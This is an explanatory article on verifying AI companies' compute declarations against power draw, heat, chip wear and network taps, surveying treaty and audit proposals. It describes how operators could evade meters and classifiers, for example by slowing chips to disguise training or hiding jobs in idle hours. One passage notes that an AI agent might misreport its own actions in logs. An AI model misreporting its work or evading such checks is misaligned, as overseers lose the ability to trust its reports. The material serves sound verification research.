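# Checking reports of AI computing against power use, heat and hardware wear

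## What it means to check a record of computing against physical evidence

Checking a record of computing against physical evidence means comparing what a company reports about its use of AI chips with the physical effects of that computing. The record is usually a log that lists each job, the chips it ran on and the hours it took. The company writes the log itself and can easily alter an entry, but the chips also draw electricity when they calculate and give off nearly all of it as heat. Over months and years, voltage and heat change the chips' transistors, and the drives that hold data and saved copies of a model wear slightly as the company writes to them. An outsider who could measure these effects could check the log against them.

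It is less obvious how much that outsider could conclude. A company with something to hide cannot compute without using energy, but it may be able to make one kind of work look like another in its energy use. It may also own the meter that measures that energy.

### Parties, reports and operations

The operator is the party that runs the chips and reports on their use. The verifier is the outside party that checks the report: a national regulator, inspectors under a treaty, or an auditor. Some papers call the operator the "prover", including *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early proposal for enforcing rules on the training of large models. Shavit assumed that the prover is a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for a party that may gain by breaking a rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. If this assumption holds, evidence that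 catches a violation only some of the time may still be worth having, since a fair chance of exposure could be enough to deter the operator. Better measurement would change little if the operator did not mind exposure.

A declaration is the operator's statement of what work its chips did. It can be as coarse as a yearly total or as detailed as a list of every job. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose something close to the latter in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. An AI company would log every workload with its chip-hours, chip type, time window and user, then publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. In their example, 64% of the company's computing goes to research that makes models more capable, 19% goes to serving customers, and 7% is idle. Hidden work, which some papers call "covert compute", is computation that the operator ran but did not declare,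 and it might be included in the 7% reported as idle.

A declaration can be false without being a lie. The risks that Dean and Larsen list as left open by their scheme include deception by executives, conspiracies that the leadership does not know about, and staff gradually coming to file capability research under another heading without anyone intending to deceive.

Most of the work recorded in these logs is training or inference. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, using data. Inference runs a finished model to produce an answer. Rules have mostly applied to training, and Shavit's framework covers only training. One reason to start there is that anyone who has a finished model can copy it undetectably and run it on consumer hardware.

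The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of floating-point operations in it. Each is a single addition or multiplication of numbers stored in a form like scientific notation, with a limited number of digits and an exponent. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, performs at most 312 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit formats common in training. At that speed, 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a figure that recurs in regulation, would take one chip about ten thousand years, or 100,000 chips 37 days. Real runs take longer because no chip runs at its peak speed the whole time.

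A count of operations depends on the number format and on which operations are included. The same A100 performs 19.5 trillion operations a second in a 32-bit format and 624 trillion in an 8-bit integer format, so an "operation" is not a fixed amount of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, count every operation the chip executes, since each one uses energy. AI developers often count only the operations the training algorithm requires. If a run repeats work after a crash, the repeated operations use energy even though the algorithm did not require them. An honest operator and a competent verifier could therefore reach different totals unless they had agreed beforehand which count to use.

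### Four questions about one declaration

A verifier who doubts a declaration may be doubting any of four things:

1. Did the declared work run?
2. Did anything else run?
3. How much ran altogether?
4. Are there sites that the operator has not declared?

A declaration of computing can mislead in several ways, and evidence that exposes one can be useless for detecting the others. Suppose an operator declares a single training run at a single data centre. It might have trained a different model of the same size, which would use roughly the same energy and produce roughly the same heat. It might have trained the declared model and also run a smaller job in the idle hours. Or the declaration might be accurate for that data centre, while a second run took place in a building the verifier doesn't know about.

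A power meter, for instance, cannot establish that the declared work ran. Kimpson and colleagues state that their whole analysis assumes it did, and they leave checking this to other methods. One is re-execution, in which the verifier runs the declared work again on trusted hardware to see whether it gives the reported result and uses the reported resources. Others rely on cryptographic proofs. Any figure Kimpson and colleagues derive for how much hidden work a power reading can rule out holds only if someone has done this separate check.

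Detecting undeclared work is also different from measuring the total, though the distinction is less sharp. A verifier might notice an unexplained rise in power one night without being able to tell how many operations caused it, or establish an upper bound on the month's total without identifying any job. Which of the two matters depends on the rule. A threshold on training compute requires measuring the quantity, whereas a ban on some type of work requires at least a way to detect the work, and preferably a way to recognise its type. Power and heat readings can't distinguish training a model for social benefit from training one for criminal misuse because, as Shavit observed, the two take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

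Instruments inside declared data centres give no evidence about undeclared sites. Shavit proposed tracking chips through the supply chain so that no operator could secretly collect more than it declared. He conceded that the industry had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and that governments might be unable to locate many of them.

This division follows, with one change, the framework in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from researchers at RAND and elsewhere. They separate checking that declared uses are accurate from checking that there are no undeclared ones, and split the second task into accounting for known data centres and ruling out hidden ones. They put undeclared work at a known site and the total amount of computing done there under one heading. It seems better to separate them here, because physical measurements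 can check one well and the other badly. Baker and colleagues also include a subgoal of checking that the declared models, data and code have the properties a rule requires, such as passing a safety test, but measurements of electricity and heat cannot help with this.

So far the operator has been the party with something to hide. A log can also be false because an AI system that did the work misreported its actions, in which case the operator may be honest but deceived. The two cases require different standards of evidence. An operator owns the building and can open a rack, swap a meter or load new firmware onto a chip, whereas an AI agent ordinarily has only the access that its software account gives it. Readings that an outside inspector has good reason to distrust might therefore be good enough for the operator to check its own agents, provided that the agents cannot write to them.

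### The signals and who controls them

Four physical signals recur in proposals and experiments. They differ in the period they cover and in whose hands the reading lies.

| Signal | What it measures | Present or past | Who controls the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Electricity that a chip, a server or a whole building draws | The present; the past only if someone kept a power trace, a record of the draw over time | The operator, if the chip reports it; the verifier, if it installs and guards its own meter |
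| Temperature | Heat from the chips, less what the cooling removes | The present, with a short lag | The operator, for sensors inside the chip; the verifier, for its own probe or thermal camera |
| Chip ageing | Lasting changes in transistors, which slow the circuits | The past, summed over the chip's working life and partly reversible | The operator, if circuits on the chip take the measurement; the verifier, if it tests the chip on its own equipment |
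| Storage wear | Use of flash memory cells, which each round of writing and erasing degrades | The past, summed since manufacture | The operator, if the figure comes from the drive's own counter; the verifier, if it tests the memory cells itself |

A verifier can check past power use and temperature only if someone recorded them at the time. Ageing and wear are attractive as evidence because they build up whether or not anyone is recording. The main ageing effect of interest is bias temperature instability, a gradual shift in the voltage at which a transistor switches. Voltage and heat cause the shift, which partly reverses when the chip is idle. Wear in flash storage is measured in program/erase cycles, each of which is one round of writing and erasing a cell. Both effects reflect accumulated use but not when it happened, so a chip used heavily for one year may look much like one used lightly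 for three.

Most of the readings that exist today are telemetry, meaning figures for power, temperature and utilisation that a chip reports about itself. These figures start with a real sensor, but they can't simply be treated as physical evidence, because the operator can in principle change them before anyone outside sees them. The sensor's output passes through the chip's firmware, then the driver, then the operator's monitoring software, and it could be altered at any of those steps. Kimpson and colleagues write that methods based on telemetry "read silicon the operator controls". Attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by hardware about its identity or state, could in principle solve this problem. But it would require tamper-resistant read paths and attested monitoring firmware, which do not yet exist, according to the same paper. Until they do, a match between an operator's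 log and its telemetry shows only that two records from the same party agree. This is some evidence that the log is accurate, since a forger would have to keep both records consistent, but it falls well short of confirming it.

An off-chip sensor is a measuring device separate from the chip it monitors, such as a meter on the power feed or an antenna, microphone or thermal camera beside the rack. Its readings can reach the verifier without passing through any chip or software that the operator controls, and inspectors could fit such devices to existing data centres. But an off-chip meter is still a form of self-report if it sits in the operator's own switch room and the operator's staff read and report it. Whether a sensor is independent depends on who installed it, who guards it and who receives the data. Kimpson and colleagues assume a meter that nobody can forge. Baker and colleagues write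 that engineers still have to design and manufacture tamper-proof enclosures for servers, and either do the same for the sensors or find suitable ones among existing products. Proposals differ over whether to rely mainly on the chips, on separate devices or on the people who work with them.

The last column of the table also omits the operator's control over the quantity being measured. The operator can change the power draw without tampering with a meter, by setting the clock speeds, number formats and fan speeds and choosing which low-power state idle chips enter. For this reason, Kimpson and colleagues do not let their verifier subtract a standard allowance for fans and idling. An operator that knew the allowance could run the fans on less power than it assumes and use the difference for hidden work.

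### Reporting and auditing at the end of 2026

For a little over a year, the United States required the kind of reports that physical evidence might test. Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required them for models whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> integer or floating-point operations. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to a letter to Congress in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). A later order, 14409, expands voluntary oversight of advanced models without introducing formal licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Since the revocation, what the public knows about how much computing goes into a model has depended largely on voluntary company disclosures and outside estimates.

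On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and that public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the same point that day. He added that laboratories normally keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Outsiders learned of their error from the company's own statement, and nobody has published a measurement that would let a third party check either that statement or the earlier estimates.

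The disclosure bears on verification in a second way. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, since clusters too small to monitor may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Someone pointed out in reply that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. Even so, if smaller runs matter, undeclared sites become harder to rule out and measurements at declared sites have to become finer. McCandlish said that Anthropic has since June recommended a regulatory threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the old one. A site with 100,000 A100s could perform about 10<sup>27</sup> operations in a year at full speed. A hidden run at the old threshold would use about a tenth of that capacity, and one at the proposed threshold about a hundredth. A verifier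 who could account for the site's computing to within 5% would notice the larger run but could easily miss the smaller one.

Outside scrutiny of AI companies is growing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how the company allocates its computing and announces a plan to embed independent evaluators, who would monitor such figures with access to internal systems and data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which dates from November, opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR, an independent evaluation group, found most informative. METR's staff had seen that evidence, but readers of the published version could not weigh it.

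On 3 December, the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post, reported the terms. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) noted that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. None of the dated commitments mentions measuring how much computing a company does. An auditor who wanted to know would presumably start with the company's own logs.

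## Three views of which evidence can be trusted

An auditor who starts with a company's logs needs something to compare them with, and researchers disagree about what that should be. Some would rely on meters that the operator does not control. Others think that power or heat readings reveal too little about what the chips did, and would rather protect the data centre's own digital records so that the operator cannot rewrite them later. A third option is to look for lasting changes in the hardware, much as inspectors can examine a reactor's core to estimate how much plutonium it has made. Nobody seems to have developed this idea for AI chips, so the case for it has to come from other fields.

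Most people who work on verification would like more than one kind of evidence. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers": security features in AI chips, taps on network cables, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Ideally, each layer could establish compliance on its own, so a flaw in one would not undermine the others. People in the field disagree about what a verifier could still conclude from one layer if the others failed, and about what to build first.

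### Meters outside the operator's control

One argument for separate meters is that an AI chip that reports on its own work may not be secure. Such a chip has to be both fast and secure, and manufacturers have mostly put speed first. Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' hardware. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for protecting data and verifying a chip's state. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in silicon after the chip is made, and replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

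A power meter avoids much of this trouble. It does one simple job, does not need to be fast, and can be fitted to existing servers. The two sides can agree on a single open design, buy the meters from suppliers that the verifier trusts, and take apart a random sample of them to look for hidden functions. Baker and colleagues admit that dedicated security devices also have a poor record, but they think a small device is much easier to secure than a leading AI chip.

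They would use such meters for "compute accounting", in which the verifier adds up the computing that the declared jobs needed and compares it with an estimate of all the computing the chips did. If the difference is small, no large undeclared job can have run on those chips. Baker and colleagues would use re-execution to check that the declared jobs ran, so even their version of metering requires some access to the operator's code and data.

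Estimating the total amount of computation is the hard part. A chip's utilisation, the share of its peak speed that it achieves, can be below 1% or around 90% depending on the workload and the software, and no simple measurement gives the rate of computation. Baker and colleagues describe three ways around this problem in an appendix.

The simplest is to count hours. A meter on each server's power supply shows when the chips were active, and the verifier works out how many of those chip-hours the declared jobs can explain:

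hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

The check then depends on the assumed utilisation. Suppose an operator declares a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations on A100s in a 16-bit format. At 50% utilisation, which Baker and colleagues say developers commonly reach in training, the run needs about 18 million chip-hours. At 35% it needs about 25 million. If the verifier assumes 50% and an honest operator managed only 35%, then 30% of the operator's chip-hours look suspicious. If the verifier assumes 35% and the operator secretly reached 50%, the operator has enough spare chip-hours for about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> hidden operations. Baker and colleagues would set the assumption high and help honest operators to reach it, perhaps with compensation. That seems workable for a familiar kind of training run, but much less so for a new kind whose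 achievable efficiency nobody outside the company knows.

Another option starts from energy. The number of operations that a chip performed over some period is

N = ∫ P(t) · e(t) dt

where P is the power draw in watts and e is the number of operations per joule at that moment. A good meter supplies P. The difficulty is e, which changes with the number format, the amount of data moving to and from memory, the clock speed, the temperature and even the wear on the hardware. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day. One reading may therefore fit several workloads with different numbers of operations. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier might obtain only a menu of possibilities, and the operator would have to account for the reading by producing the results of one of them.

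Even an exact value of N can exceed what an honest operator declares, because N includes repeated operations. Developers often have chips recalculate intermediate results during training instead of storing them, which saves memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of an operator that declares 10<sup>25</sup> operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. If a verifier allows every operator this margin, one that recalculates nothing can hide extra work equal to half of what it declares. Allowing no margin would force honest operators to train less efficiently. This is mostly not a problem for inference, because chips running a finished model do not normally repeat operations in this way.

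The last option is pattern matching, in which the verifier counts only the chip-hours when power draw, or some other physical reading, follows the pattern that a declared and checked job should produce. The verifier could find that pattern by running the job on similar chips under its own control, or the operator could calculate it from a model of the workload. Baker and colleagues worry that someone might squeeze a job into fewer hours while keeping the expected pattern, and they call for research on whether this is possible. Pattern matching could also support counting hours, because a change that made training unexpectedly efficient might alter the pattern too.

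Scher and Thiergart looked more closely at how an operator might defeat such a comparison. Their report considers two ways to use readings such as power draw, network traffic and the share of a chip's circuits in use. In one, a country trains a classifier on workloads that it has run and labelled on its own chips, then applies it to readings from another country's data centre. They expect this to fail because the other country's chips, software and models may differ from everything in the training data, and because its engineers can run whatever code they like to make prohibited work resemble permitted work. If training typically used 40% of a chip's capacity and inference 20%, an operator could disguise training by halving its speed. This would double the time or the number of chips needed, which a determined state might accept. Elsewhere they suggest that a slowdown of about 20% could be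 enough.

Their alternative is a signature check, in which inspectors get temporary access to the code, confirm that the chips are doing a permitted job, and record the readings while it runs. After that they need only the readings, unless these stray too far from the baseline or the operator introduces a new kind of workload, in which case they look at the code again. The check has to recognise only a short list of permitted jobs on the very machines where they run, rather than prohibited work in any form an opponent may give it, as the classifier must. Scher and Thiergart think the check could be ready in under two years and might plausibly hold up against competent opponents. But nobody tried to cheat in the studies behind their optimism, and the two do not know how much a job's signature varies from week to week. Inspectors might also find it hard to confirm that the code they are shown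 is the code running on the chips.

They are more hopeful about a measure that restricts the chips instead of observing them. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while text inference can run in separate groups of perhaps 128. In their worked example, which uses figures from Llama, ordinary training needs about 131 gigabytes a second between groups, 1.5 million times the roughly 85 kilobytes that inference needs. Methods that let distant chips train together with less communication reduce the training figure to about 13 megabytes a second. A limit of 125 kilobytes a second would still be enough for inference and far too little for training, and inspectors could check the cabling without seeing any code. The limit reduces what a false entry in the operator's log could conceal, because a group of 128 chips can train models only up to a certain size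 by itself, but it does not test the log.

Baker and colleagues do not promise much precision from off-chip evidence. They think it suits situations where a fairly small share of undeclared computing would not matter much, which probably means the early years of an agreement, before better algorithms make small amounts of computing dangerous. Kaplan's disclosure about the size of Anthropic's recent training runs suggests that those years may be few. Keeping errors small could also require millions of sensors, one for every chip, whereas one per rack would be cheaper but less exact. Baker and colleagues list predicting the power draw of a given workload on a given cluster as an unsolved problem, and all three ways of accounting need some version of that prediction.

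### Protected records from inside the data centre

Metering would face a different objection even if the meters were perfect. Cankaya's working draft on agreements between rival states, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, argues that a model's total training compute, or the split between training and inference, is "not sufficient" evidence against hidden development or use. Cankaya imagines a treaty that requires approval for each AI system before anyone uses it and bans certain uses of approved systems, such as fraud and covert influence campaigns. Power readings would not reveal such misuse, so the verifier would need evidence that identifies each computation, down to a single pass of data through a model.

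Cankaya proposes to get trustworthy evidence from network cables. A tap on the cable copies the traffic in and out of a group of servers and computes hashes of it. A hash is a short string that changes completely if anyone alters the data, and nobody can practically recover the data from it. The verifier receives only the hashes. The operator keeps the traffic and a manifest listing which job each piece belongs to. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the operator must bring the matching data into a sealed auditing room inside its own facility. There, each side's computers rerun the work, check that it produces the recorded output, and release a verdict only if the two sides agree. An operator that has lost or changed the data fails the check immediately.

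The attraction of random checks is that their number does not grow with the size of the data centre. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that n random checks find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

After 300 checks without a failure, the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the records are false, and after 3,000 checks that fewer than 0.1% are. This works against the covert adversary that Shavit also assumed, because such an operator must avoid failing even one check. But the percentages apply only to records that the taps captured, so they don't bound the amount of work that produced no traffic or whose traffic left by another route.

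The proposal also relies less than other digital schemes on hardware that both sides have to trust. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that two rival states would both accept, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Someone at a factory can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical doping of its transistors, which leaves the layout intact and is nearly impossible to see even under an electron microscope. Each side therefore relies only on its own processors. Optical splitters give the operator a copy of everything the verifier's tap sends out, so the operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that no secrets left with them. The splitters are little more than fused glass fibres, which both parties can inspect.

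Re-execution may not exactly reproduce an honest operator's work, because computers round the results of floating-point arithmetic, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. Cankaya proposes that the operator record the model of chip, the software versions, the exact model parameters, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests each pass handled together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment during inference. Some mismatches will still come from faulty memory or a bug in the auditing software. The parties would need to agree on how to tell such faults from cheating, and Cankaya leaves this question open.

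Keeping secrets safe may be harder than doing the calculations. Scher and Thiergart point out that in some futures where states would want this kind of verification, an AI model's code and parameters could be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. Cankaya's plan keeps the code and parameters inside the operator's facility, but the verifier's machines still have to process them there.

The most detailed design for a tap comes from Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They place a "Secure Gateway Device" where traffic enters and leaves a data centre of 100,000 chips or more. The device computes hashes, overwrites parts of each network packet where an operator could hide a message, and removes patterns in packet timing. Some of the overwritten parts have to be unpredictable for the network to stay secure, so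 both sides contribute to the random numbers that fill them. The device is still only a design, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

A tap at the boundary is meant to stop the results of hidden work from getting out. Cankaya and colleagues state that it does not prevent the work itself. They consider it realistic to hold leaks through radio signals, power lines and similar routes below a few kilobits a second, but much harder to eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters would take about 500 years to leak out, while a page of text would take well under a minute. The taps would therefore protect much better against someone removing a secretly trained model than against someone secretly using one.

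Baker and colleagues would also like to tap the connections between individual chips, which carry the calculation itself. But the fastest of these run through hardware packaged with the chips, which manufacturers would have to redesign, and taps further away capture less. Cankaya would look for hidden work that sends nothing across a tapped cable by using the captured evidence to estimate how busy the hardware was, then comparing this with what it produced. This is also compute accounting, but with digital records instead of a power meter, and Cankaya is waiting for others to publish the research on it. The draft does include analog sensors, but they are meant to detect illicit communication, not measure computing.

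Others would protect the records at their source, inside the chip. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power use. It also has the basic equipment for attestation, including a secret key that Nvidia fuses into each chip at the factory. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries a valid signature, and it can then use the key to sign a statement about its own state. Anyone with the corresponding public information can check that a genuine chip signed the statement. If protected firmware signed the operation count as well, the verifier could read the total directly instead of inferring it from power draw. Baker and colleagues think that on-chip methods could eventually have smaller margins of error than any other method.

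However, the signature can be trusted only if the key is secret and the firmware reports accurately. Nvidia designed these features for cloud customers who share hardware and do not trust one another. In verification, the party with a motive to cheat owns the chip and can take it to a laboratory. If the operator is a state and the chip's designer is one of its companies, the designer might even be helping. For this reason, Cankaya recommends that the field put very little effort into processors that two rival states could both trust. So people who agree that a verifier needs detailed records can still disagree completely about attestation.

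Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed how close such mechanisms are to use. The review rates twenty of them on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that working prototypes or products exist; "near-term" means that engineers have work to do but need no fundamental research; "requires R&D" means that the idea is plausible but has no working prototype; and "speculative" means that there is no clear way to build it. These are the ratings that bear most closely on checking a declaration:

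| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for coarse detection; near-term for identifying AI work |
| Classifying workloads from their readings | Currently deployable if the operator cooperates; near-term if it tries to evade |
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable |
| Attestation with existing commercial features | Near-term |
| Attestation that could withstand a state | Requires R&D |
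| Attestation of what a workload did | Requires R&D |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Cryptographic proof of training, with partial re-execution | Requires R&D |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. For on-chip mechanisms, the review cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. Space on the chip is a smaller obstacle. One proposal would scatter 10,000 security blocks across an H100, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they would take up less than 1% of the chip. Ansari doubts, though, that blocks so small leave room for defences against electrical attacks.

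The ratings favour metering less than the table might suggest, because they describe whether someone could build a mechanism and give little indication of whether it would be accurate. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that no published study had measured how often power-based detection of training raises a false alarm, and that nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against deliberate evasion. It is therefore hard to see why robust classification is rated "near-term", when Scher and Thiergart expect a determined operator to defeat a classifier at modest cost. Ansari's list also has no separate entry for taps that record hashes of network traffic. Cankaya chose that approach largely to avoid waiting for new chips, so the long timetable for on-chip mechanisms does not count against it.

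### Physical change as a record of past use

Meters and taps provide no evidence of what happened before they were installed. If two governments signed an agreement next year, neither would have trustworthy readings from this year's training runs. Lasting physical changes might provide evidence of those runs.

This has worked in nuclear arms control. A state that has made plutonium for weapons may declare how much it produced. The obvious evidence is its operating records, but it could have altered them. In 1993 the physicist Steve Fetter proposed checking such declarations against the reactor itself, an approach he called "nuclear archaeology". It works especially well for reactors with a graphite core. The graphite slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going, and it stays in place while operators replace the fuel around it many times. It also contains traces of elements such as boron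 and titanium.

Neutrons change these impurities in a predictable way. Natural boron is a mixture of two isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses. Boron-10 absorbs neutrons very readily and boron-11 hardly at all, so the ratio of boron-10 to boron-11 falls as the reactor runs. To a first approximation, the total exposure Φ, meaning the number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre, is

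Φ = ln(R<sub>0</sub> / R) ÷ σ

where R<sub>0</sub> is the natural ratio, R is the ratio in the sample, and σ is a constant that expresses how readily boron-10 absorbs neutrons. The inspector does not need to know how much boron the graphite contained at the start, because only the ratio matters and nature supplies its initial value. After long exposure little boron-10 remains, and inspectors turn to titanium and other elements that change more slowly.

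The same neutrons turned uranium in the nearby fuel into plutonium. Analysts can use a computer model of the reactor to convert the exposure at one point into the amount of plutonium made around it. They do this for samples from many places, estimate the values in between, and add up the total for the whole core. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States developed this into the graphite isotope ratio method and tried it on a British power reactor. The usual figure for its error is a few per cent of the plutonium made over a reactor's lifetime. For a state with a large stockpile, that could still be enough for many weapons, so the method can support or contradict a declaration but can't account for every kilogram.

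A second precedent is testing chips for earlier use. Dealers sometimes remove old chips from discarded circuit boards and sell them as new, which is dangerous when the buyer builds aircraft or medical equipment. Transistors slow down with use, and engineers have developed tests that look for this slowing, for instance by comparing a heavily used circuit with a rarely used one on the same chip. These tests show that ordinary use can leave a measurable trace. However, they mostly detect whether a chip has been used at all, which is easier than measuring how much it has been used, as a verifier would need to do.

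The strongest argument for using wear on AI chips as evidence is that an operator can edit a log in seconds but cannot easily restore a worn component to its earlier state. On this view, if an operator declares that 10,000 chips stood idle for a year, a sample of them should show less wear than chips that trained models day and night. If the verifier could test the chips on its own equipment, it would not need sensors in the building during that year or access to code, and it would not have to rely on the chips' firmware.

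Nobody appears to have published a proposal to check AI accelerators' logs against wear on the chips, or a test of one. None of the twenty mechanisms in Ansari's review relies on wear. Baker and colleagues mention it in their appendix on analog sensors, but only as one of the factors that change a chip's energy efficiency and that a verifier may have to correct for. The argument in the previous paragraph is therefore an extrapolation, and no known advocate has worked through its difficulties.

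The comparison with graphite shows several weaknesses of chip wear as evidence. Natural boron gives every graphite sample nearly the same starting isotope ratio, but new chips of the same model differ in speed, so the verifier might need measurements from when they left the factory. Part of a transistor's ageing also reverses, whereas a boron atom that has absorbed a neutron does not change back. A reactor's design and fuel determine how neutron exposure relates to plutonium production, while a chip's ageing depends on voltage and temperature and only indirectly on how many operations it performed. Finally, a technician can replace a chip in minutes, whereas a reactor's graphite core cannot be replaced unnoticed, so anyone who relies on wear must also be able to show that the chip being tested is the one in the log.

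Wear also has the weakness Cankaya finds in every total. At best it would show that a chip had been used heavily, but not what it had been used for.

### Where the views part

Some of these differences are about what rules to write, and experiments cannot settle them. Others are about facts that somebody could measure.

1. Does the rule concern a quantity or a kind of use? Cankaya's objection to totals is convincing for the treaty in the working draft and loses most of its force for a simple cap on computing.

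2. How cheaply can an operator make prohibited work look permitted? If the price is a 20% slowdown, power readings will deter hardly any state. If staying close to a recorded signature costs far more than that, Scher and Thiergart's check becomes attractive. This is probably the disagreement that new measurements could do most to resolve.

3. Who is the operator? Cankaya assumes a government in league with all its companies, with the best hackers in the world. Ansari distinguishes that case from a company trying to avoid the cost of compliance, against which signed firmware and similar existing techniques could be adequate. Ansari would also settle for hardware on which tampering leaves evidence, as nuclear inspectors do, and would not wait for hardware that resists every attack. Evidence that is too weak for a treaty might serve a national regulator well.

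4. What has to be beyond the operator's reach? For metering, it is the meter and every power cable, including those from backup generators. For taps, it is every route by which data could leave. Attestation requires a key that the operator cannot extract and a manufacturer that will not help it, and a test of wear requires proof of each chip's identity.

5. How much error is acceptable, and error in what? A meter might leave 5% of a site's computing unexplained. Three thousand random checks might show that fewer than 0.1% of the recorded jobs are false. The second figure looks fifty times better, but it describes the jobs in the record, and the first includes whatever never entered the record. A site could pass the random checks perfectly while a twentieth of its computing went to hidden work.

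6. Must the evidence cover the past? An agreement that applies only to future training runs can require meters and taps from its first day. One that begins with each side declaring what it has already done would have to rely on old logs, on the people who were there, or on whatever the hardware has retained.

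## How much hidden computing an energy reading leaves possible

Kimpson and colleagues measured how widely the energy per operation varies on an Nvidia A100 and calculated how much hidden work that variation could hide. If the verifier has only a power meter and a way to check the number format, the upper limit on hidden work is slightly more than the chip could do at full speed in the format the operator declared. Extra assumptions reduce the limit to about 6%, but most of that reduction depends on observing the chip's clock, which nobody can yet do in practice.

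### From watts to operations

The analysis starts from a straight line:

P = rF + P<sub>0</sub>

P is the power in watts, F is the number of operations per second, and r is the energy that each additional operation takes. P<sub>0</sub> is the overhead power, which the chip draws whether or not it is calculating. It includes the power used by cooling, idle circuits and current leaking through the transistors.

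Suppose the overhead is 80 W and the chip performs 100 trillion operations a second at 1.5 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) each. The chip then draws 230 W. It would draw the same power at 75 trillion operations a second and 2 pJ each, or at about 136 trillion and 1.1 pJ. A verifier who doesn't know the energy per operation can't tell these cases apart.

Most of the energy in r goes into charging and discharging parts of the circuit as bits flip between 0 and 1. To a good approximation,

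r = α · (C ÷ n) · V<sup>2</sup>

where C is the electrical capacitance of the circuit, α is the fraction of it that switches in each clock cycle, n is the number of operations that the chip completes per cycle, and V is the supply voltage. Clock speed does not appear, because a faster clock increases power and the rate of operations in the same proportion. It matters indirectly, though, since chips raise their voltage to run at higher clock speeds.

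To find out how much r varies, Kimpson and colleagues had an A100 multiply square matrices with 2,048 rows and columns. Each multiplication takes about 17 billion operations, whatever values the matrices contain. They ran it with 60 combinations of number format, data values and data location. Energy use ranged from 0.786 pJ to 19.5 pJ per operation, a factor of about 25.

| What varies | Why the energy per operation changes | Most expensive ÷ cheapest |
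|---|---|---|
| Number format | Longer numbers need wider circuits | 13.5 |
| Data values | Some sequences of numbers flip more bits than others | 1.88 |
| Data location | Fetching numbers from more distant memory switches more circuitry | 1.04 |
| Voltage | Energy rises with the square of the voltage | About 1.5 (an estimate) |

The cluster's settings did not let the researchers control the clock speed, so they estimated the voltage figure by assuming that voltage can vary by about 10% either way from its usual level.

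Other studies have also found that data values affect a chip's power use, even when the arithmetic is the same. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022), Bhalachandra and colleagues compared fixed and random numbers in the same matrix multiplication on an A100, and suspected that random numbers use more power because they flip more bits. With random numbers the chip drew 67% more power and ran about 4% slower, according to a summary in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026). Together, these figures imply about 74% more energy per operation, close to what Kimpson and colleagues found in other number formats. According to the same summary, Gregersen and colleagues found changes in power approaching 40% on an A100 in 2024, and repeated some of the tests on an H100 and two other GPU models.

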